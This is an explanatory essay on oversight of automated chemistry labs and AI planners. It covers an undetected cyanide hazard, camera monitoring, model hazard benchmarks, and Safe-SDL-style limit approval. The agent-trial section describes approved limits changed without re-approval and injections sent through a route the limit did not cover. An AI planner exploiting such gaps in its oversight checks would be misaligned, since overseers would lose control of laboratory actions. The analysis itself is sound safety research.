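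Once chemists know about the gas, they can add the missing function. Exposure limits have existed for decades. In the entry *Hydrogen cyanide*, the US workplace health institute NIOSH recommends a short-term limit of 4.7 parts per million in air and lists 50 parts per million as immediately dangerous to life or health. The laboratory would also need a detector. A detector in the room would read close to zero as long as the fume hood worked, however much gas the reaction produced. Like the relief valve that stays shut, it would give the model no warning before the first dangerous reading. A detector in the vessel's exhaust would show how the amount of gas changes with the settings, but someone would have to work out what exhaust concentration is acceptable. If the standard procedure always forms some gas, a limit of zero would leave the search without a safe seed.

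People are not a reliable substitute for the detector. The University of Illinois' *Overview of Hazards* notes that hydrogen cyanide smells of bitter almonds, but many people cannot smell it.

### Gases, storage, waste and context

Some hazards are hard to add to the model even after chemists discover them. The process for making gefapixant, a cough medicine, produces a trace of cyanide as a by-product. *A Holistic Strategy for Cyanide Control and Safety for Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2021) reports that conventional process and analytical methods were inadequate for controlling it. A constraint function has to return a number after every experiment, so if the usual test does not work in the reaction mixture, chemists must either develop a new one before safe optimization can begin or control the hazard some other way.

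SafeOpt links each measurement to the experiment that produced it, but some materials become dangerous only after long storage. Oregon OSHA's *Hydrogen Cyanide (HCN) Cylinders* (1994), a memo that first appeared in 1981, warned that old cylinders of liquid hydrogen cyanide still in storage could explode, since the liquid can slowly form unstable material as it ages. The manufacturer had stopped selling the liquid in 1968 and set up a programme to recover the cylinders. A self-driving laboratory that stores its samples could have a similar problem on a smaller scale. A sample that passes every test on the day of the experiment can become unstable months later, when the optimizer has stopped collecting data. The laboratory would have to label each sample with a disposal date, and a chemist would have to know which samples need an early one.

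Waste containers can mix materials that no experiment combined. According to a Chromatography Online article on cyanide analysis, the acidity of stored hazardous waste needs monitoring because waste that becomes too acidic can release hydrogen cyanide and expose people nearby without their knowledge. Suppose two campaigns share a waste container, and one produces waste that contains cyanide while the other varies the concentration of acid, as the diazo study did. Both campaigns can stay within their own limits while the second gradually makes the container dangerous. A constraint function for either campaign would not reveal this, because the acidity of the waste depends on everything both have discarded. Using separate containers would be simpler than improving the model.

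The same settings can also be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. A centrifuge spins samples in a rotor, and some rotors have a sealed lid. At the same speed, time and temperature, a tube that cracks in a rotor without a sealed lid only makes a mess if it holds salt water, but can release a fine mist into the room if it holds toxic or infectious material.

Even a centrifuge's speed setting can be ambiguous, because some machines take it in revolutions per minute and others as a multiple of gravity, and the conversion depends on the rotor (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Experiment-as-Code Labs*). At 4,000 revolutions per minute, a sample 10 cm from the axis experiences about 1,800 times gravity, while one at 18 cm experiences about 3,200 times. A technician who changes the rotor overnight therefore changes the experiment, even though the optimizer's settings stay the same.

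Boerner (2020) reported on a graduate student in California who worked with three other peptide coupling reagents and, over three years, developed an allergy so severe that she could no longer enter the building where they were used. The ACS roundtable advises laboratories to exclude people with a known sensitivity from such facilities. Whether a campaign with these reagents is safe therefore depends partly on who is in the building, which no instrument on the reactor measures.

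A programmer could add some of this context to the model as extra variables, such as the type of rotor or whether the lid is sealed. But someone would first have to realize that each variable matters, which is the same difficulty as with the cyanide.

### Rules about incompatible reagents

A chemist who approves an experiment might recognize a dangerous combination from its ingredients, without any measurement. Software can do part of this with a list of forbidden combinations, for example through the constraint functions that Gryffin accepts. Yang and colleagues propose a broader version, in which scientists or AI agents describe each experiment in a standard format and software checks it against safety rules, the equipment's capabilities and an up-to-date record of the laboratory's state. The software repeats some checks while the experiment runs. If the record includes the rotor's lid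 and the sample's hazard class, the software could block any run that would spin toxic material in an unsealed rotor. The team has run a real experiment this way in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan, which shows that the approach works with physical equipment but not how many hazards it would catch.

A rule against combining Oxyma and DIC is easy to write today and would have stopped every affected experiment, but nobody had a reason to write it before September 2019. A laboratory could not have found the hazard by testing every combination of its reagents, because 200 reagents form 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, and a pair may react only in certain solvents or proportions.

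The rule is harder to write correctly than it looks. The ACS roundtable's warning covers carbodiimides in general, a family of reagents that includes both DIC and TBEC, the replacement Sigma-Aldrich recommends. A rule against using Oxyma with any carbodiimide would therefore block TBEC, while a rule against using Oxyma with DIC alone would allow other carbodiimides that the roundtable warns about. A chemist has to decide how far the evidence extends and update the rule when new results appear.

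Names are another source of mistakes. Oxyma is also sold as OxymaPure, its chemical name has at least two common forms, and it appears as "OPTIMA" in the heading of the roundtable's own warning. Software searching a reagent list for "Oxyma" could miss some of these, so the rule should use a registry number or the chemical structure.

### Cameras in the laboratory

Watching is a separate human checkpoint, and cameras can do part of it. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system from the University of Liverpool, whose automated chemistry laboratory has three mobile robots. The system is designed to check whether people are wearing lab coats and to detect possible fires or a person who has collapsed.

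The system uses two kinds of camera station. The first has a colour camera that also measures distance. One program finds the people in the picture, and a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, then checks things such as whether a person is wearing a lab coat or standing up. If the coat is missing, a loudspeaker plays a reminder and the system tries to keep the robots away from that person.

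The second kind has an infrared camera that measures temperatures between 20 and 400 °C at chosen places, such as a hotplate. If a reading passes a threshold, the model uses a map of the laboratory to pick safer positions for the robots. The system also sends a message to the staff, who decide what to do. The team set the threshold to 55 °C for its tests. A laboratory would have to adjust it for each reaction, since the Suzuki coupling that Molins and colleagues optimized reached 70 °C or more in normal operation.

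The team tested the system in simulation with recordings from the real laboratory. For the lab-coat test, people labeled 2,000 images by hand. The 2025 preprint reports 97% performance at spotting hazards and 95% at deciding what the robots should do. The version that Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published the next April reports 88% for spotting hazards and the same 95% for decisions. These figures don't measure the rate of prevented accidents, and a correct answer about a lab coat matters much less in practice than one about a fire.

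At 88% accuracy, the system would get about one case in eight wrong. This may be tolerable for something that stays in view. If the camera had an independent 12% chance of missing a person without a coat in each picture, it would have a 0.2% chance of missing that person in three pictures in a row. Real errors are less independent, because an odd angle or a pale shirt can cause the same mistake in every picture.

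Repetition would not help with the cyanide. The gas is colourless, and the reaction that produces it runs at 20 °C, the bottom of the infrared camera's range. The only sign Chemist Eye might detect is a person who has already collapsed. Chemist Eye is a useful addition to an unattended laboratory, where a fire might otherwise go unnoticed for hours, but it cannot replace a gas detector.

### AI models tested on laboratory hazards

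AI models that accept both text and images could in principle do more than a camera system with fixed questions, because they can combine images with chemistry knowledge from their training. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 of these models on 164 laboratory tasks, which ranged from single actions, such as pouring a liquid, to work that requires moving around the laboratory. A robot photographed workbenches, fume hoods and sinks with cameras on its head, torso and wrists. Each task had one of four safety levels. At the lowest, the robot may proceed alone. At the second-highest, it must stop and alert someone, and at the highest, it must refuse.

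The test has two parts. The first has 1,439 multiple-choice questions. In the second, the model identifies what is unsafe in the scene, explains what could go wrong and proposes a plan. The team then compares its answers with those of human annotators. The safety score combines the results of the second part.

| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Dangerous tasks classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
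| Humans | 92.0% | 87.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 77.1% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-o3 | 78.5% | 48.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 70.0% |

The last column covers tasks at the two highest safety levels. Nearly all the errors there appear to be underestimates of the danger. GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger of about a third of these tasks, while humans did so for 5.5%.

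GPT-5.2 has the highest safety score in the table and GPT-4o the lowest, yet GPT-5.2 recognized fewer dangerous tasks. The safety score seems to be an average of ten measures, so a good explanation or a well-ordered plan can make up for a missed danger. A laboratory that wants a model to stop dangerous experiments should use the last column and ignore the average. Multiple-choice results are also a poor guide, since GPT-4o and Claude-4-Sonnet both scored 73.2% but their safety scores differ by almost ten points.

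False alarms also matter, because people stop paying attention to a system that objects to everything. It appears from the detailed scores that GPT-5.2 found about 70% of the unsafe factors the annotators had marked, but that fewer than half of the factors it named were among them. Some of the others may have been real hazards that the annotators overlooked.

The ranking warrants caution. The team used GPT-5.2 to generate many of the tasks from examples written by experts, which may have given that model an advantage. The results also cover only models available by March 2026. Newer models may do considerably better, so the gap between models and humans could already be smaller.

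However, even a perfect score would not show that a model could have identified the cyanide problem in 2018. Sun and colleagues based the tasks on US workplace safety rules and the international system of hazard labels, and humans supplied the correct answers. If the test had included the two coupling reagents before the discovery, the expected answer would have been that the combination was acceptable, and a model that classified it as hazardous would have lost points.

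A model might be able to suggest such a hazard from the chemistry alone. Oxyma contains a cyano group, a carbon atom bonded to a nitrogen atom, and hydrogen cyanide is that group with a hydrogen atom attached. But if a model listed every small toxic molecule that a mixture might conceivably release, many of the warnings would be false, because cyano groups are common in organic chemistry and usually stay attached to the rest of the molecule. Gui, Adjiman and colleagues later used theoretical calculations to study how the gas forms, in *Uncovering the Most Kinetically Influential Reaction Pathway Driving the Generation of HCN*. They already knew which product to look for, so their task was much easier than searching through every possible reaction.

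### Human reviewers missed it too

Human reviewers missed this hazard too. For ten years, chemists chose this pair of reagents, approved procedures that used it and recommended it to each other, partly because they considered it safe. Requiring a chemist to approve every experiment would not have prevented any release of the gas before the discovery, and it would have added delay and perhaps some false confidence.

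Publication did not correct everyone's view at once. In 2023, four years after the finding, *Fast Solution-Phase and Liquid-Phase Peptide Syntheses* still described the combination of DIC and Oxyma as the benchmark in peptide synthesis and praised its "excellent safety profile". The praise is understandable, because the comparison was with additives that can explode. But a chemist who relied on this description would have approved the experiment, and an AI model that had learned from it might have done the same. By then, a rule in the planner would have been more dependable, provided that someone had added it.

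Chemists can also replace a known hazard with an unknown one. They adopted Oxyma because HOBt can explode, and some are now adopting TBEC because DIC and Oxyma react to release hydrogen cyanide. Each replacement is reasonable given the evidence, but the newest reagent has the shortest record of use.

Still, people found the problem by measuring something that a yield calculation does not require. A self-driving laboratory could easily discard this kind of evidence. Suppose it analyses every sample by NMR, and its software converts the desired product's signal into a yield and passes only that number to the optimizer. A hydrogen cyanide signal could then appear in every spectrum without affecting the search.

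Such a laboratory would have an advantage over a manual one if it kept the complete spectra. Software could flag any signal that does not match a known ingredient or product, and a chemist could examine the unexplained signals once a week instead of approving each experiment. This would be a better use of the chemist's time, because approving another routine coupling would achieve nothing. The software would still miss a gas that escapes before the analysis or a compound below the detection limit.

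Approvals also need to change when the knowledge behind them does. A chemist who approved a six-month campaign with DIC and Oxyma in August 2019 would have had to reconsider in September, when McFarland and colleagues published their results. The equipment would not have signaled a problem, so someone would have had to read the paper and recognize that it applied to the running campaign.

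## Safe-SDL and an authorization-bounded agent, where people approve limits instead of experiments

Approving every peptide coupling would not have revealed the hydrogen cyanide, and it would have taken a great deal of a chemist's time. In two proposals from 2026, a person instead approves the limits of a whole campaign, and software checks each action against them. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a general design for laboratories in which an AI model plans the experiments, and Liu and colleagues tested a narrower version on a real instrument. Both use a language model as the planner, but the same checks could apply to a Bayesian optimizer.

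### Operational design domains

The term "operational design domain" comes from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions, such as road type and weather, in which a car may drive itself. *Safe-SDL* writes a laboratory's domain as a set of permitted states:

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m}

Here x describes the whole laboratory, not just one experiment's settings, and includes temperatures, pressures, robot positions, the stock of materials and how far a procedure has got. Each function cᵢ is one rule. A temperature limit of 110 °C becomes T − 110 ≤ 0, and other rules can keep incompatible reagents apart or make one step wait for another.

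This is broader than the list of forbidden settings a chemist gives Gryffin, because it can cover things that build up between experiments. In the diazo study, for example, the solution in the collecting vessel was more dangerous than the 1.4 mL in the reactor. A rule could limit the volume collected, if something weighs the vessel. But as with the cyanide, a domain contains only the rules somebody thought to write.

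The paper makes safety engineers and compliance officers responsible for writing the limits, and scientists responsible for the aims of the research. It also acknowledges that a fixed domain keeps the laboratory within conditions people have already studied, and it leaves how to widen a domain safely to future research. SafeOpt could do some of this by expanding its safe set inside a domain that people have approved.

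### Control barrier functions

SafeOpt decides whether an experiment may start. A control barrier function works during the experiment and corrects commands before they reach the equipment. It needs a safety margin h(x), which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit, and a model of how the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) · u

The term f(x) covers what happens without any command, such as heat loss, and g(x) · u is the effect of the command u. The software may send a command only if

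L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) · u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first two terms add up to the margin's rate of change, dh/dt. α is an increasing function that is zero when the margin is zero, and a common choice is α(h) = γ · h. The rule then becomes dh/dt ≥ −γ · h, so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. If the planner's command breaks the rule, the software replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

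Suppose a vessel must stay below 110 °C, so that h = 110 − T. The heater warms it by u degrees per minute, and it loses 0.02 · (T − 20) degrees per minute to the room. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the rule allows

u ≤ 0.02 · (T − 20) + 0.1 · (110 − T)

If the planner keeps asking for 4 K per minute, the heater behaves as follows.

| Temperature | Margin | Highest heating allowed | Heating applied |
|---|---|---|---|
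| 80 °C | 30 K | 4.2 K/min | 4.0 K/min |
| 100 °C | 10 K | 2.6 K/min | 2.6 K/min |
| 105 °C | 5 K | 2.2 K/min | 2.2 K/min |
| 110 °C | 0 K | 1.8 K/min | 1.8 K/min |

At 110 °C, the heater only replaces the heat that the vessel loses, so the temperature cannot rise any further.

Control theorists have proved that a system that starts in the safe set and always obeys this rule will stay there. *Safe-SDL* applies their result and adds no new theorem. Like LoSBO's guarantee, this one has no failure probability, but it depends on an accurate model, continuous measurement and a command strong enough to keep the system within the limit.

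The example shows how much each of these matters. Suppose the mixture also heats itself by 3 K per minute, which the model leaves out. The vessel would still be warming by 3 K per minute when it reached 110 °C, and switching off the heater would only slow this to 1.2 K per minute. If there is no self-heating but the software reads the thermometer only every 15 minutes, the heating it allows at 100 °C would take the vessel to 113 °C before the next reading.

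A chemist therefore needs to know how much heat the reaction produces, information T2 lacked for its second reaction. If somebody has studied the reaction in a calorimeter, a barrier function could also cover the moves between certified settings, which SafeOpt does not.

### Transactional execution

Because laboratory equipment takes discrete commands and needs time to carry them out, *Safe-SDL* adds a procedure modelled on database transactions. It calls the procedure CRUTD, after the first five of its six steps:

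1. Create: the planner requests a change and the software logs its reasons.
2. Read: the software reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
3. Undergo: a simulation of the laboratory, known as a digital twin, carries out the change.
4. Test: the software checks the simulated result against the domain and the safety margins.
5. Do: the equipment carries out the change, and the software aborts if the readings differ too much from the simulation.
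6. Confirm: the software checks that the laboratory has reached the intended state.

The simulation covers the whole path from the old state to the new one, so it could detect the problem with the flow reactor that slows its pumps before its bath has cooled. SafeOpt's certificates don't detect this problem.

If a step fails, the procedure aborts and rolls back. The rollback may restore the records and release the equipment, but it cannot take a reagent back out of a mixture. The flask may still need a quench or some other physical backup, which someone has to prepare in advance.

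### The evidence for Safe-SDL

In the paper's most detailed example, a planner generates a command to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, and the software rejects the command. The planner then generates a plan to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the software accepts. The paper calls this a documented intervention, but it does not name the reaction or report measurements from the run. The spike occurred only in the simulation, so the example cannot show how accurate the simulation was.

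Other evidence comes from tests in which AI models often fail to recognize laboratory hazards. These results are a good reason to put checks between a model and the equipment, but they don't show that the paper's checks work. The paper also describes existing systems that use parts of the design, such as the laboratory operating system UniLabOS. The paper reports no failure rate for the complete design, and a closing note leaves "empirical deployment results" to future versions.

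The paper argues that an AI error would have to get through several independent layers to cause harm. But the layers may not be fully independent. If the domain check, the simulation and the barrier function all rely on the same thermometer, and it reads 5 K too low, all three will be wrong.

Its rule for reducing supervision also seems too lenient for serious hazards. The paper describes six levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully independent. At level 1 a person approves every step, at level 2 a person watches continuously, and at level 3 the laboratory runs by itself within its domain while someone is on standby. A laboratory moves from level 2 to level 3 after a record without incidents, typically "hundreds of successful operations", and drops back automatically after an incident. But 300 operations without an incident only show, with 95% confidence, that the incident rate is below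 about 1% per operation. At a rate of 1%, a campaign of 40 experiments would have a 33% chance of at least one incident.

### An agent that measured samples within approved limits

Liu and colleagues ran a real trial, which *Safe-SDL* lacks, but their task was much less dangerous. Their language-model agent looked for the best way to turn p-toluidine into the dye 4,4′-dimethylazobenzene. It proposed a 28-well plate with six oxidant systems at four strengths, plus four controls. Chemists reviewed the design and prepared the plate by hand. The reactions ran for 16 hours, and people then stopped them and filtered the mixtures before the campaign's measurements began.

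The agent then chose which wells to analyse, and in what order, on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. A researcher had approved the objective, the wells, the analytical method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections, and had separately switched on the agent's permission to act. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If the researcher had had to approve each injection, the instrument would have been idle for most of that time.

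The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, all in the first 52 minutes.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

These refusals show that the checks work on ordinary mistakes. The agent never requested an unapproved method or more injections than the limit allowed, so the trial did not test whether the software would have blocked either. Nobody used the emergency stop or the button that cancels the agent's current turn. The team also did not test a campaign in which a warning sign pauses the work until a person decides what to do.

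The emergency stop blocks new submissions but lets an injection already under way finish. This is sensible for an analytical instrument. On a reactor, it would leave the heater on, so the laboratory would also need a shutdown that acts on the equipment itself.

### How the approved limits changed

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without a second approval. The campaign used 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

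The consequences here were trivial, but a temperature limit could change in the same way. Approving limits protects a laboratory only if every later change to them goes through the same approval, including changes by people who can edit the database. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

The agent had also submitted 11 single injections before anyone approved the campaign. These went through a separate route that needs only the general permission to act, and they did not count towards the limit. More than a third of the agent's 31 injections fell outside the approved campaign. A chemist who signs a limit of 20 experiments should check whether the equipment accepts requests by another route that the limit doesn't cover.

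The size of the limit may affect an agent's behaviour too. The team ran 23 more campaigns on a simulated instrument that returned the earlier measurements. With tighter limits, the agent usually reached the best well at about its seventh injection. When the limit allowed enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st, though this was a single campaign and may not be typical.

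Liu and colleagues say their evidence comes from one reaction, one instrument and one physical campaign. They describe their checks as operational rather than chemical, meaning that the software controls which requests reach the instrument but does not judge whether an experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a separate hazard assessment before a person approves the limits. The trial is good evidence that software can hold an agent to a list of permitted actions. But the reactions were already over, so even a badly chosen measurement was very unlikely to cause a fire, and the trial provides almost no evidence about what the list should include for a dangerous reaction.

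### Whether the samples matched the record

The trial also provides evidence on whether equipment does what the software records it as doing. According to the records, all 28 wells held prepared samples. Two gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed transfers. It flagged a third as a poor draw, so about one well in nine had a problem.

The measurements could reveal this because people had added the same amount of a reference compound, acetanilide, to every well. If the acetanilide signal is missing or weak, something went wrong with the sample, whatever the reaction produced. Without the reference compound, the software might have recorded a failed transfer as a failed reaction and steered the search away from a good recipe.

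People had filtered and transferred these samples by hand, so the result is weak evidence of how often robots fail. It does suggest a cheap check that other laboratories could copy, but the check detects a problem only after it has happened. If the missing liquid had been a solvent that absorbs heat, the reaction could have overheated before anyone measured a sample.

A measurement can succeed and still confirm the wrong compound. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected ring-shaped by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish the two, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add NMR spectroscopy as a second method. The Confirm step in a transaction has the same weakness, because it can only detect differences that the instruments can measure.

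### An expert who picks each batch

The framework of Stricker and colleagues keeps a person much closer to the experiments. Its case study simulates a two-week culture of hamster cells that make a protein, with eight settings to choose. The goal is a high product concentration with purity above 80%. After ten starting experiments, the expert sets minimum requirements and picks a batch in every round.

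In the first round, the expert required only a 60% predicted chance of meeting the purity limit, because few candidates did better. If five independent experiments each have a 60% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 8%. After six rounds, the model had improved enough for the expert to require 90%. Three candidates passed, so the expert cut the batch from five to three. This is a reasonable way to handle a quality limit, but the early thresholds would be far too risky for a pressure limit.

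To measure the value of the expert's choices, the team compared four artificial decision-makers over 30 rounds from five random starts. The first always picked the candidate with the best true result, which the program looked up in the simulator, and the second always picked the worst. The third picked the candidate with the model's highest prediction, and the fourth picked the one with the greatest uncertainty. The first did best, followed by the third.

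The comparison with ordinary Bayesian optimization is less favourable. The paper's abstract claims that an expert with perfect knowledge performs better than the algorithm, but its supporting information describes the two as comparable. No real chemist has perfect knowledge, so a real chemist would probably pick experiments no better than the algorithm in this simulation. Stricker and colleagues say the framework isn't meant to outperform Bayesian optimization and warn that a person can introduce bias. They also cite a study of semiconductor manufacturing in which experts helped early in a search but the algorithm was more efficient later.

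The requirements had a clearer effect. When the perfect expert could choose only candidates above a minimum probability of meeting the purity limit, violations fell, and stricter minimums reduced them further. This supports approving limits over approving experiments, since the benefit came from a threshold that a person could set in advance. However, the evidence comes from one simulated process with a simulated expert.

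### Approving experiments, approving limits or relying on interlocks

*Safe-SDL* borrowed its domains from self-driving cars, and *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) also compares laboratories with other autonomous technologies. The 2024 paper argues that safety must become a central concern as these laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry, with safeguards against failures ranging from near misses to catastrophes.

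The comparison with cars supports approving limits instead of individual experiments, because nobody could approve each turn of a steering wheel. But the comparison is imperfect, because cameras can detect many of the conditions that define a car's domain, such as rain or a closed road, while a reaction mixture can leave its domain without changing any reading, as one did when it released cyanide.

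The table compares the three approaches for a laboratory that runs 20 campaigns of 50 experiments a year.

| | Approve every experiment | Approve each campaign's limits | Rely on monitoring and interlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews per year | 1,000 | 20 | None |
| When it acts | Before each run | Before the campaign, then through software | During the run |
| What it can stop | A proposal that the reviewer recognizes as dangerous | Any action outside the limits | A change that a sensor detects in time |
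| Main weakness | Slow, and repeats the reviewer's blind spots | One wrong limit applies to all 50 experiments | Misses hazards without a sensor |

Approving every experiment can cause long delays. Forty reactions of three hours each take five days if the equipment runs around the clock. If a chemist has to approve each one between 9 am and 5 pm, only three can start each day, and the campaign takes 14 working days.

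Interlocks add no delay and can react faster than any person. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which can take a material above 3,000 K within milliseconds. Human supervision during such a run offers no protection, so the paper recommends limiting the available energy and fitting relief devices that work even if the control system fails. But someone still has to choose a relief device's size and opening pressure, and T2's choices were inadequate.

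These approaches work best together. An interlock can stop a run that goes wrong inside approved limits, and the limits can keep the search away from reactions that no interlock could stop in time. It is less clear whether approving every experiment would add much to the other two.

### Whether reviewers keep paying attention

One objection to having people approve every experiment is that they will stop reading carefully after hundreds of similar proposals. *Safe-SDL* warns that too much information makes operators less vigilant and that oversight could become a "rubber-stamp function". This is plausible, but the paper gives no measurements of how laboratory reviewers behave.

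Reviewers could become less attentive when dangerous proposals are rare. If 1 in 500 is dangerous, a reviewer sees 499 harmless proposals for each dangerous one and nearly always finds that the software was right. A laboratory could measure the effect by adding deliberately unsafe proposals to the queue, with the equipment blocked from running them, and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

Approving limits instead of experiments leaves more time for each decision. At three minutes each, 1,000 experiment approvals a year take 50 hours. That time would allow two and a half hours for each of 20 campaigns, enough to read the calorimetry data and question the safe seed. But people can approve limits hastily too. The researcher in the dye campaign changed the approved number of injections within 20 minutes, though they may simply have changed their mind.

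Someone who approves every experiment has one advantage: they see new results as they arrive. If the thermal margin fell from 30 K to 12 K and then to 5 K, an attentive chemist might ask why before allowing the next run, and could find a mistake in the limits. Reviewing the same proposal fifty times without new evidence would add little.

Software could ask a person for review only when the evidence warrants it. *Safe-SDL* suggests doing so when operations approach the edge of the domain or enter a new situation. Approaching the edge would be a poor trigger for a Bayesian optimizer, because its search tends to concentrate there and the reviewer would soon face the same stream of similar requests.

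A better trigger would be a result far from the model's prediction. If the model is accurate and its errors follow a bell curve, about three in 1,000 results will differ from the prediction by more than three standard deviations. A chemist could properly investigate three false alarms a year. But the trigger would come too late if the first such result were an explosion.
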